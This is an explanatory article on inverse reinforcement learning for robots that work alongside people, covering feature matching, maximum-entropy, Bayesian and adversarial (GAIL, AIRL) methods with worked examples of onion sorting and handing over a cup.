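# Inverse reinforcement learning for agents that work with people: adversarial methods, safety and transparency

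## What does it mean to infer a person's preferences from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person or machine is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action. A robot or program can then use this function to choose its own actions. Researchers use IRL when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down.

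In a produce shed, workers stand on opposite sides of a conveyor and remove blemished onions. In *Dec-AIRL*, Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) asked whether a robot arm could watch two people do this and then replace one of them. Besides telling good onions from bad, the robot would have to learn the habits of practised sorters, who turn an onion over before judging it and pause when the other person's hand is already over the belt. No one gives the robot a list of these habits or tells it how much each one matters relative to speed.

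An engineer could try to write the list by hand. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, show why this is often difficult, using the example of a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The engineer gives the car one point for any action that brings its speed closer to that of the car it will follow, and subtracts a point for any action that does the opposite. This rewards the car for matching the speed of traffic, but not for keeping a safe distance from the car in front or for leaving room for the car behind, so the engineer has to add terms for both and tune them against each other.

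### States, actions and rewards

IRL reverses the problem of reinforcement learning, which describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

On the onion line, Suresh and colleagues described a sorter's state with four variables: where the onion is (four possible values), where the hand is (four), whether the onion looks good, looks bad or is still unknown (three), and whether both sorters are reaching for the belt at once (two). Together these give 96 states. A sorter has six actions: turn to a new onion, pick it up, inspect it, put it back on the conveyor, drop it in the reject bin, or wait. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For instance, inspecting an onion that looked good sometimes reveals a blemish on the underside. "Markov" means that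 these chances depend only on the present state and action.

The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. A common way to build one is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Each feature φ describes one aspect of the situation, and its weight w sets how much that aspect counts. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) uses six yes-or-no features for a human onion sorter. One equals 1 when the sorter puts a good onion back on the conveyor, and another equals 1 when the sorter puts a bad one back. Weights of +1 and −1 on these two would describe a sorter who minds letting a bad onion through about as much as wasting a good one. With +1 and −10, the sorter would rather throw away several good onions than let one bad one through. An observer infers the sorter's preferences by estimating these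 weights.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a starting state is the average, over everything that might happen, of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of the same reward now. The action-value Q(s, a) is the total that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Picking up an onion may earn nothing in itself and still have a high Q, because it leads to a correct decision two steps later.

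In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the agent searches for a policy with the highest value. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward, sees the next state and adjusts its policy. Much of the difficulty comes from delayed rewards. In chess, for example, the agent receives the result only at the end of the game and must then work out which of its moves led to it.

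### Inferring the reward instead of copying the actions

IRL starts from the same model with the reward function missing. The learner has a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from someone doing the task, and must find the reward function that best explains them. This is the reverse of reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to produce behaviour. More than one reward function always fits the demonstrations, so the result is an estimate.

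Behaviour cloning uses the same recordings but doesn't infer a reward. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the correct output, much as one trains a program to label photographs. The resulting policy may make the robot wait when a hand is over the belt, but it doesn't represent the purpose of waiting.

That gap matters when circumstances change. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a city quickly and has example routes from an expert driver. A cloned policy might reproduce the expert's turn at a particular junction, but it has little to go on at a junction the expert never visited. IRL would look for what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner could then choose similar roads in any district. Cloning is also prone to a kind of drift called covariate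 shift. A small error takes the robot into a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where its next error is likely to be worse, until it reaches a state that no demonstration covers.

The general argument, which Arora and Doshi trace to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a policy useless while the reward function still holds. Suppose the robot at the conveyor has a gripper that drops one onion in ten. A person with a steady hand can lift and turn every onion, but the robot would bruise a good part of the crop if it copied that habit. If it had instead learned how much the sorter minds spoiled onions, it could work out that it should lift fewer of them.

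Whether the reward carries over depends on its features. Suppose the driver in the city avoided one road because of a school, and the road also had a low speed limit. A robot that attributed the choice to the speed limit would drive past a school on a road with a higher limit. IRL is also slower than cloning because most of its algorithms must find a new policy each time they revise the reward. Arora and Doshi warn that the computation required grows disproportionately with the size of the problem. Cloning may work well where an expert can come back to help. In a procedure called DAGGER, the robot acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the robot reached, and the robot trains again on the enlarged record.

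The idea of inferring preferences from choices is much older than machine learning. Economists and psychologists call these revealed preferences. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), current work on revealed preferences typically deals with single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with sequences in which one choice affects the next. Russell introduced IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), partly in the hope of building models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

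Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which contains three algorithms. Two need the expert's complete policy. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is usually all that is available. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Arora and Doshi list later work that resembles each. In one project, a remotely controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from a reward function with 24 features, inferred from an expert's flying. In others, researchers predicted taxi routes. A robot on the sorting line needs both abilities, since it has to do the job and foresee what the person opposite will do.

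Many recent methods, including the one that Suresh and colleagues built for the onion line, are called "adversarial". The word refers to a way of training, not to an attack on the robot or its partner. Two neural networks compete during training. The discriminator learns to tell recorded demonstrations from behaviour generated by the robot's policy, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator cannot tell from the demonstrations. Researchers then extract the reward function from the discriminator.

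### Why a partner is harder than a model to copy

A robot that works alone can treat its surroundings as fixed, just as the air around a helicopter follows the same physics whoever is flying. But a person working across a conveyor from a robot may act differently with a new partner.

In an MDP, that person's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, because the state of the belt a second from now depends on what both workers do. Some older methods treated the other agent this way, as noise in the environment. But a partner adapts to the other worker. The demonstrations show two humans accommodating each other, and a human may reach sooner or hang back when the other worker is a machine, which recordings of two humans contain no examples of.

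The partners also see different things. Suresh and colleagues describe a robot that mistakes the human's good onion for a bad one. It expects the human to reach for the bin, so it moves to put its own onion on the conveyor and meets the human's hand there. The robot understands the task correctly, but only the human knows that the onion is good.

People also change what they are doing. A colleague may decide halfway through a shift to check only the large onions, or someone with different habits may take over. Suresh and colleagues leave this for later work. They suggest reward functions that depend on the type of teammate, and further learning on the job when a human departs from the demonstrations.

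Mistakes are also more serious when a robot works with a person, because the person can be hurt. A robot that feeds a patient may put the spoon near an eye, whereas a robot handling onions alone would only waste food. This danger also limits how the robot can learn, since trial and error involves trying bad actions. Gammelli and colleagues single out robots that work closely with humans as machines for which this risk is significant. Demonstrations let such a robot start with behaviour that is better than chance.

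### People who choose well, most of the time

To infer preferences from actions, an observer needs an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. The simplest is that people always take the best action, but a single mistake violates it. If a sorter who dislikes blemishes once lets a bad onion through, then under that assumption no reward function that favours binning bad onions can explain the recording.

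The usual replacement is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person takes better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with their value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s. For a single choice without later consequences, the reward R replaces Q. The rationality parameter β is zero or more. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose any action. As β grows, the person comes closer to choosing the best action every time.

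Suppose a sorter holding a blemished onion can put it in the bin or on the conveyor, and values the bin one point more. The sorter chooses the bin 73% of the time if β = 1 and 95% of the time if β = 3. Tripling the gap in value has the same effect as tripling β, so an observer cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones by their choices alone.

The model allows an observer to infer a preference even when the sorter occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose the sorter puts nine blemished onions in the bin and returns a tenth to the belt. If the sorter cares about blemishes, with the one-point gap and β = 3, the probability of that sequence is 0.953⁹ × 0.047, or about 0.03. If the sorter is indifferent, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Even with the mistake, the sequence is about 31 times as likely if the sorter cares about blemishes as if the sorter is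 indifferent.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits the model to Luce (1959) and to Ziebart and colleagues (2010). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives two derivations of the formula. In the first, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the choices are spread over the options. In the second, which comes from economics, a person always makes the best choice, but which choice is best depends partly on passing influences that the observer cannot see. Averaging over those influences gives the same probabilities. Under this second account, an apparent mistake in a recording may have been a sensible response to something that was not recorded.

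With a single fixed β, the formula treats all departures from the best action as random noise, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out, but people have systematic biases. A sorter who never looks at the underside of an onion errs in only one direction, and an observer using the model may mistake this habit for a preference.

The formula also doesn't describe someone who is still learning the job. A new recruit may be wrong about which onions buyers reject, and may act on that belief consistently. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models the learner's choices as following their current estimate of the reward. It assumes that the total error of that estimate over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. If the assumption holds, an observer who watches for long enough can learn the true reward from a person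 who did not know it at the start.

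## How is a reward function computed from demonstrations?

Most IRL algorithms start with a guess at the weights in the reward function, compute how someone with those weights would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the weights, and repeat. Three classic approaches from 2004 to 2008 broadly follow this pattern. Feature matching returns a policy, maximum entropy returns one set of weights, and Bayesian inference returns a probability for every set of weights.

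A small example is enough to work through all three by hand. A robot has to pass a cup to a seated person. It can take a short path near the person's face, which lasts 1 second, or a detour that lasts 2 seconds and stays clear of the face. Closeness is 1 on the short path and 0 on the detour. Ten recordings show people doing the same job, and in eight of them they take the detour. The reward function is

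R = −w₁·time − w₂·closeness

so w₁ is the cost of a second and w₂ is the cost of passing near the face. The short path earns −w₁ − w₂ and the detour earns −2w₁, which makes the detour better by w₂ − w₁.

### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to match a demonstrator's performance without necessarily finding the demonstrator's reward. They describe a policy π by its feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

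μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w · μ(π), the sum of each weight times its feature expectation. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the true weights are. If their feature expectations are at most ε apart and the weight vector has length at most 1, their values differ by at most ε.

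The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

In the cup example, people average 1.8 seconds and a closeness of 0.2. Suppose the algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the short path, at 1 second and closeness 1. The people are 0.8 seconds slower and 0.8 less close, so the weights that best separate them from this policy reward longer times and penalise closeness equally. Under those weights, the best policy always takes the detour, at 2 seconds and closeness 0. The people's average lies on the line between the two policies, so no weights give it a higher reward than both, and the algorithm stops.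 The robot can then choose a path at random before each handover, taking the detour 80% of the time, which gives the same average reward as the people's behaviour under any weights.

While computing this result, the algorithm used a reward that favours slowness, which probably nobody wanted. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers performance but not the reward. The robot also copies the two short paths, even if they were mistakes.

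The method assumes that the engineer has listed the right features and can solve the planning problem in step 4, but not that the demonstrator is optimal. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a given accuracy rises with 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error quadruples that number. Each round requires a complete reinforcement-learning run.

Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. They ran the method for 30 rounds on each style and chose a policy by inspection, and each chosen policy reproduced the demonstrated style. The method does not distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones, so it reproduced the collision-seeking style too, with the learned policy averaging 0.133 on the collision feature, compared with 0.117 in the demonstration.

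### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves a choice open, because in most tasks many mixtures of policies produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle it by choosing the probability distribution over whole trajectories that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as even as possible. When actions have predictable results, that distribution gives a trajectory ξ the probability

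P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R(ξ′)) over every possible trajectory ξ′. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. An algorithm finds them by climbing the gradient of the log-likelihood, which has a simple form:

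gradient = demonstrated features − expected features

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average amount of each feature in the demonstrations minus the average the model predicts with its current weights. If the people in the demonstrations collect more of a feature than the model predicts, gradient ascent raises that feature's weight. When actions have predictable results, the log-likelihood has no local maximum lower than the global one, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

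For the cup, the formula gives

P(detour) = exp(−2w₁) / (exp(−2w₁) + exp(−w₁ − w₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₂ − w₁)))

Start with both weights at zero. The model predicts a detour half the time, with an average of 1.5 seconds and a closeness of 0.5. The demonstrated averages are 1.8 and 0.2, so the gradient is +0.3 for time and −0.3 for closeness. Both features enter the reward with a minus sign, so a step of size 1 lowers w₁ to −0.3 and raises w₂ to 0.3. The predicted share of detours rises to 65%, and after another step to 71%. The climb ends when the prediction reaches 80%:

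exp(w₂ − w₁) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so w₂ − w₁ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

At that point w₁ = −0.69 and w₂ = 0.69. Every step moved the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum never changed. Had the climb started with both weights at 1, it would have ended at w₁ = 0.31 and w₂ = 1.69. Both answers fit the recordings perfectly, as does any other pair on the same line:

| w₁ (cost of a second) | w₂ (cost of closeness) | Predicted detours | Extra time worth spending to avoid the face |
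|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | any amount, since waiting is itself a benefit |
| 0.31 | 1.69 | 80% | up to 5.5 seconds |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 80% | up to 2.4 seconds |
| 10.00 | 11.39 | 80% | up to 1.1 seconds |

These rewards could lead the robot to take different paths in a new room where the detour takes longer. Another thousand recordings of the same choice would not distinguish between them, but recordings of a different choice would. For example, if people were split evenly between the short path and a 3-second detour, then w₂ = 2w₁, and solving the two equations together gives w₁ = 1.39 and w₂ = 2.77.

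*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the general rule that the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their action-values. We can therefore infer only the differences between action-values from choices, not the values themselves. The figure of 1.39 also depends on setting the rationality parameter β to 1; with β = 2 it would be 0.69.

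The maximum-entropy and Boltzmann-rational models give the same probabilities for a single choice, but they can differ over a sequence of choices. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, one that branches off at the start and two that share a road before they split. A model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction, using the value of the best route beyond it, gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. When Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on taxi trips not used for training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely routes matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model.

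Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives a version of the junction formula that agrees with maximum entropy here. It replaces the value of the best onward route with the logarithm of the sum of exp(value) over all onward routes, so the shared road gets a higher value because it keeps two routes open. As a side effect, if the cup robot's software listed two nearly identical detours, the same weights would predict a detour 8 times in 9 instead of 8 times in 10, although the person's preferences had not changed.

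Maximum entropy needs the transition probabilities and the same list of features as feature matching. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues also assume that this randomness has little effect on behaviour. That assumption may not hold for the onion robot, because its unreliable gripper makes lifting less worthwhile.

Most of the computation goes into the expected features. A sorter with six actions has more than 60 million possible sequences of ten actions, too many to list at every step of the gradient ascent. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the last time step and compute, for each state, the combined weight of all the action sequences that could follow. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, and from those the expected features. The algorithm repeats both passes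 whenever the reward weights change.

### A probability for every reward

Maximum entropy reports one point on the line of equally good answers, and the starting guess decides which. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep all the answers and attach a probability to each. They begin with a prior P(R), which expresses how plausible each reward function is before any observation, and update it by Bayes' theorem:

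P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D | R)

Here D stands for the demonstrations. The likelihood P(D | R) multiplies together one Boltzmann-rational term for each recorded action, using the action-values of the best policy for R. The result is called the posterior. For the cup, with β = 1 and p standing for the probability of a detour, it is

P(w₁, w₂ | D) ∝ P(w₁, w₂) × p⁸(1 − p)²

Ten recordings leave w₂ − w₁ uncertain. They are about 7 times as probable if the difference is 1.39 as if it is 0, and about 4 times as probable as if it is 3. With a hundred recordings in the same proportion, the first ratio exceeds 200 million. The posterior forms a ridge above the line w₂ = w₁ + 1.39. More recordings make the ridge narrower but no shorter, and only the prior favours one part of it over another. A prior that excludes negative weights rules out the person who enjoys waiting. A prior centred on zero that favours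 small weights over large ones moves the estimate back towards that person.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing the prior to fit the task. If most states probably matter little, they suggest a bell-shaped prior centered on zero. If the task has a few goals and many unimportant states, they use a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. They also assume that the demonstrator is pursuing the reward rather than exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change over time, which excludes someone who is still learning the job.

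For tasks larger than the cup example, no one can write the posterior down exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves from one reward function to a neighbouring one, always accepting a more probable neighbour and sometimes accepting a less probable one. Over many moves, it visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Comparing a neighbour with the current reward function requires the action-values under the neighbour, which normally means solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by keeping the current best policy and revising it only when the new reward function makes some other action better.

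A robot can choose its actions by averaging the sampled rewards and planning for the average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. But in an average, a small chance of a very bad outcome can count the same as a larger chance of a mild one. If only a few sampled rewards heavily penalize passing near the face, a robot that plans for the average may still pass near it.

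### Why the inner loop is slow

The cup example needed no planning because the robot made only one choice, between two paths. In a longer task, the algorithm has to plan again each time it changes the reward. Researchers describe this as an outer loop over rewards with an inner loop of planning.

A standard way to plan is value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly updates each one from the states that can follow. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep is roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or about 55,000 for the onion sorter's six actions and 96 states. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.95 about 90 sweeps reduce the error to 1% of its initial size. That takes about 5 million operations in total, which is trivial for a computer.

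The computation stops being trivial when the states are described in finer detail. If four measurements with 30 possible values each replaced the sorter's four variables, there would be 810,000 states, and one sweep would take about 4 trillion operations unless most transitions were impossible. A fifth measurement would multiply the number of states by 30, and this exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

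Neural networks can approximate the values without listing every state, but they don't remove the loop. In *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a maximum-likelihood method took about 510 seconds on average for each pass of the outer loop on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. At that rate, it could complete about 170 passes in a day. Bayesian sampling can be slower, because each sample may need its own planning run. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) adds more computation by also sorting demonstrations into groups with different rewards, and it spreads the sampling over parallel processors.

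Economists met the same problem earlier, and Rawat and Rust describe a shortcut that Hotz and Miller published in 1993. It estimates the probability of each action directly from the recordings and uses those probabilities instead of planning repeatedly. If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the method solves K + 1 systems of linear equations at the start and none while it searches for the weights. The weights are less precise, however, because they inherit errors from the estimated probabilities. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop in another way and is reported to be up to a thousand times faster.

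### Working back from action-values

Several recent methods exploit the fact that planning is much easier in reverse. Going from a reward to the action-values takes many sweeps. Going from the action-values to the reward takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the next state)

If an algorithm can estimate Q from the demonstrations, it never has to plan inside a loop.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts with a reward that can be read directly off the data, the logarithm of each action's probability. For the cup, this gives −0.22 for the detour and −1.61 for the short path, which differ by 1.39 as they should. This reward contains no more information than a cloned policy. To learn more, the engineer has to supply a fact that isn't in the recordings, such as the reward of one reference action in every state.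 The method then trains a classifier to predict the person's actions, solves a linear equation for the action-values, and computes the reward from them.

The outside fact isn't always necessary, because the paper proves that any reward in the equivalent family compares policies correctly as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. When they change, the wrong reward from the family can compare policies incorrectly, so avoiding the loop saves computation but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

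In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get the action-values, Q, from a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random noise and refining it in steps towards what the demonstrators did. For any action close to theirs, the trained policy gives the direction of change that would make the action more typical of the demonstrators. Under the maximum-entropy model, and with no action favoured in advance, this is also the direction in which Q rises fastest.

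Their method has three stages, each run once. The first fits a Q function to these slopes. The slopes show how Q varies between actions in one state but not how high it is overall, so the second stage estimates an offset for each state. It favours offsets that imply small rewards and sets the value to zero where the task has ended. The third computes the reward by subtraction.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three mazes, a kitchen with four subtasks, a robot hand manipulating a pen, and a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. The method took between 0.43 and 1.87 hours per task, including the time to train the diffusion policy, and was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the quickest of eight other methods on each task. The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, against 0.69 for the next best method. Results worsened with half or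 a quarter as many demonstrations, because the slopes are reliable only near recorded actions. The method also needs actions that vary continuously, so it could help choose the exact curve of the robot's arm but not decide between two fixed paths.

A single reward estimate doesn't show which other rewards would explain the demonstrations about as well. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reversal to the Bayesian approach. Instead of drawing samples, they use variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. They assume that the posterior over action-values (Q) is roughly bell-shaped and train a neural network to output its mean, its spread and the correlations between actions. The subtraction then turns uncertainty about Q into uncertainty about the reward.

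A test of the new method's uncertainty estimates used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each. A 90% interval should contain the true reward for 90% of squares, and the new method's intervals contained it for 90.1%. The figure for AVRIL, an earlier variational method, was 52.1%, so its estimates were far too confident. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, policies from the new method averaged 70.8, compared with 75.4 for a slow but accurate sampling method and −22.2 for AVRIL.

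The method also works on inputs far too large for sampling. Trained on raw pixels from two Atari games, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no uncertainty over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Bajgar and colleagues used their method's uncertainty to choose which situations to request demonstrations in next. The resulting policies clearly outperformed those learned from demonstrations in randomly chosen situations.

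The uncertainty was less useful for avoiding bad outcomes. On the grids, Bajgar and colleagues also trained a cautious policy that maximised its average result over the worst 10% of plausible rewards. When evaluated with the accurate sampling method, it scored 49.7 in those worst cases, barely above the 49.0 of the policy that planned for the average reward. Under the true reward, the cautious policy scored 66.9, compared with 70.8 for the other policy. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that the method captures the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its centre. The preferences of a person who strongly objects to a cup near the face would lie in those extremes.

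## What does the adversarial version do differently?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) improves the robot's policy and its reward function in small alternating steps, instead of solving a complete planning problem for every new guess at the reward. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the robot learns what its actions do by trying them. AIRL, published in 2017, combines ideas from two 2016 methods. Guided cost learning inferred a reward from trials on a real robot, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trained a policy against a discriminator.

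### Sampling instead of planning

Maximum-entropy IRL has to compute Z, the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from the trajectories that a robot actually tried. If the robot's policy produces a trajectory ξ with probability q(ξ), then

Z = average of exp(R(ξ)) / q(ξ)

over the trajectories it produces. In the cup example, the fitted reward made exp(R) four times as large for the detour as for the short path. Call the two values 4 and 1, so that Z is 5. A robot that picks each path half the time gets 4/0.5 = 8 from every detour and 1/0.5 = 2 from every short path. These average 5, but a handful of trials could give an estimate well off the mark. A robot that takes the detour 80% of the time gets 4/0.8 = 5 from one path and 1/0.2 = 5 from the other, so a single trial gives the exact answer. That robot is following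 the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward, which means that a better policy also gives a better estimate of Z.

Guided cost learning therefore learns the reward and the policy together. The robot tries a few trajectories. The algorithm uses them to adjust the reward, then improves the policy slightly for the new reward before the next few trials.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to slide a plate into a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. The researchers had also tried writing a reward by hand for the plate task, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The learned policy placed the plate every time and poured successfully in 84.7% of trials. An earlier sampling method, which did not improve its policy between samples, succeeded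 in 0% of plate trials and 10% of pouring trials. With a simpler reward that did not use a neural network, the robot never poured successfully.

The learned reward was less useful on its own. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch on the pouring reward, the policy's success rate fell to 34%. They concluded that for complex skills the reward explains the demonstrations only in situations close to those the robot has tried, and suggested that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

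### GAIL learns a policy but no reusable reward

If the aim is a policy, learning a reward first may be unnecessary. Ho and Ermon (2016) made this argument in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They proved that if an algorithm can choose any reward function, infers one from an expert, and then trains a policy on it, the policy visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. The reward only serves to enforce that match, so an algorithm could aim for the match directly.

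GAIL's discriminator receives a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the demonstrations. (Ho and Ermon's formulas use the opposite labels.) The policy learns to choose actions that raise D.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert at controlling a simulated humanoid with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target.

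For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

where ρ_E and ρ_π are how often the expert and the policy visit that state and take that action. Once the policy matches the expert, the two frequencies are equal and D is 0.5 everywhere. A new robot trained on that output would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

Stopping earlier doesn't fully solve the problem, because D then depends on how far the policy had progressed when training stopped. As Rawat and Rust point out, how often an agent visits a state depends on the transition probabilities, so a reward taken from GAIL's discriminator also depends on the training environment.

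### The AIRL discriminator

The contest in GAIL comes from generative adversarial networks, which researchers had developed to produce realistic images. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved that guided cost learning is the same kind of contest with one change. The discriminator receives the policy's probability of producing each trajectory, so it only has to learn the part of the calculation that concerns the expert, which is a reward function.

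Their proof dealt with whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented that version and found that it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks, because a discriminator that judges entire trajectories overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. AIRL judges single steps instead:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

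Here π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of the action, which the algorithm fills in, and f is the function that it learns. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D separates these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. Give each recorded step the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, and return to step 1.

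The reward in step 3 has a simple form. Since 1 − D = π / (exp(f) + π), dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominators and leaves exp(f) / π. Taking logarithms gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The policy therefore receives f plus a bonus that is larger for actions it rarely takes. Averaged over the actions the policy takes, this bonus equals the policy's entropy, so step 4 is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

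In the cup example, the people take the detour with probability 0.8 and the short path with probability 0.2. The table shows what happens if step 2 finds the best possible discriminator each time.

| Robot's share of detours | D for the detour | D for the short path | Signal for the detour | Signal for the short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.12 | 0.69 |
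| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that starts by choosing each path half the time gets D = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for the detour and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for the short path. The signals of 0.47 and −0.92 push it towards the detour. If it overshoots and takes the detour 90% of the time, the signals change sign and push it back. At 80% both signals are zero and the robot's choices stop changing.

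GAIL's discriminator would output the same values of D and also end at 0.5. But in AIRL, f is −0.22 (ln 0.8) for the detour and −1.61 (ln 0.2) for the short path in every row of the table, and it keeps those values when training ends.

The result is general. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) must equal the expert's probability of the action, and f = log π_E(a | s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1,

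log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s), the value of the state, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all the actions available there. The difference Q − V is called the advantage of the action. It measures how good an action is relative to the state in which the expert takes it.

An advantage function is a valid reward in the room where people recorded the demonstrations. But like a cloned policy, it favours the detour because people took it, whether or not the path still goes around the person's face.

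### Separating the goal from the route

Reward shaping explains what is wrong with the advantage. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a long trajectory, each later state's number is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state, which no action can change. The best policy therefore stays the same. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that, if the transition probabilities are unknown, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

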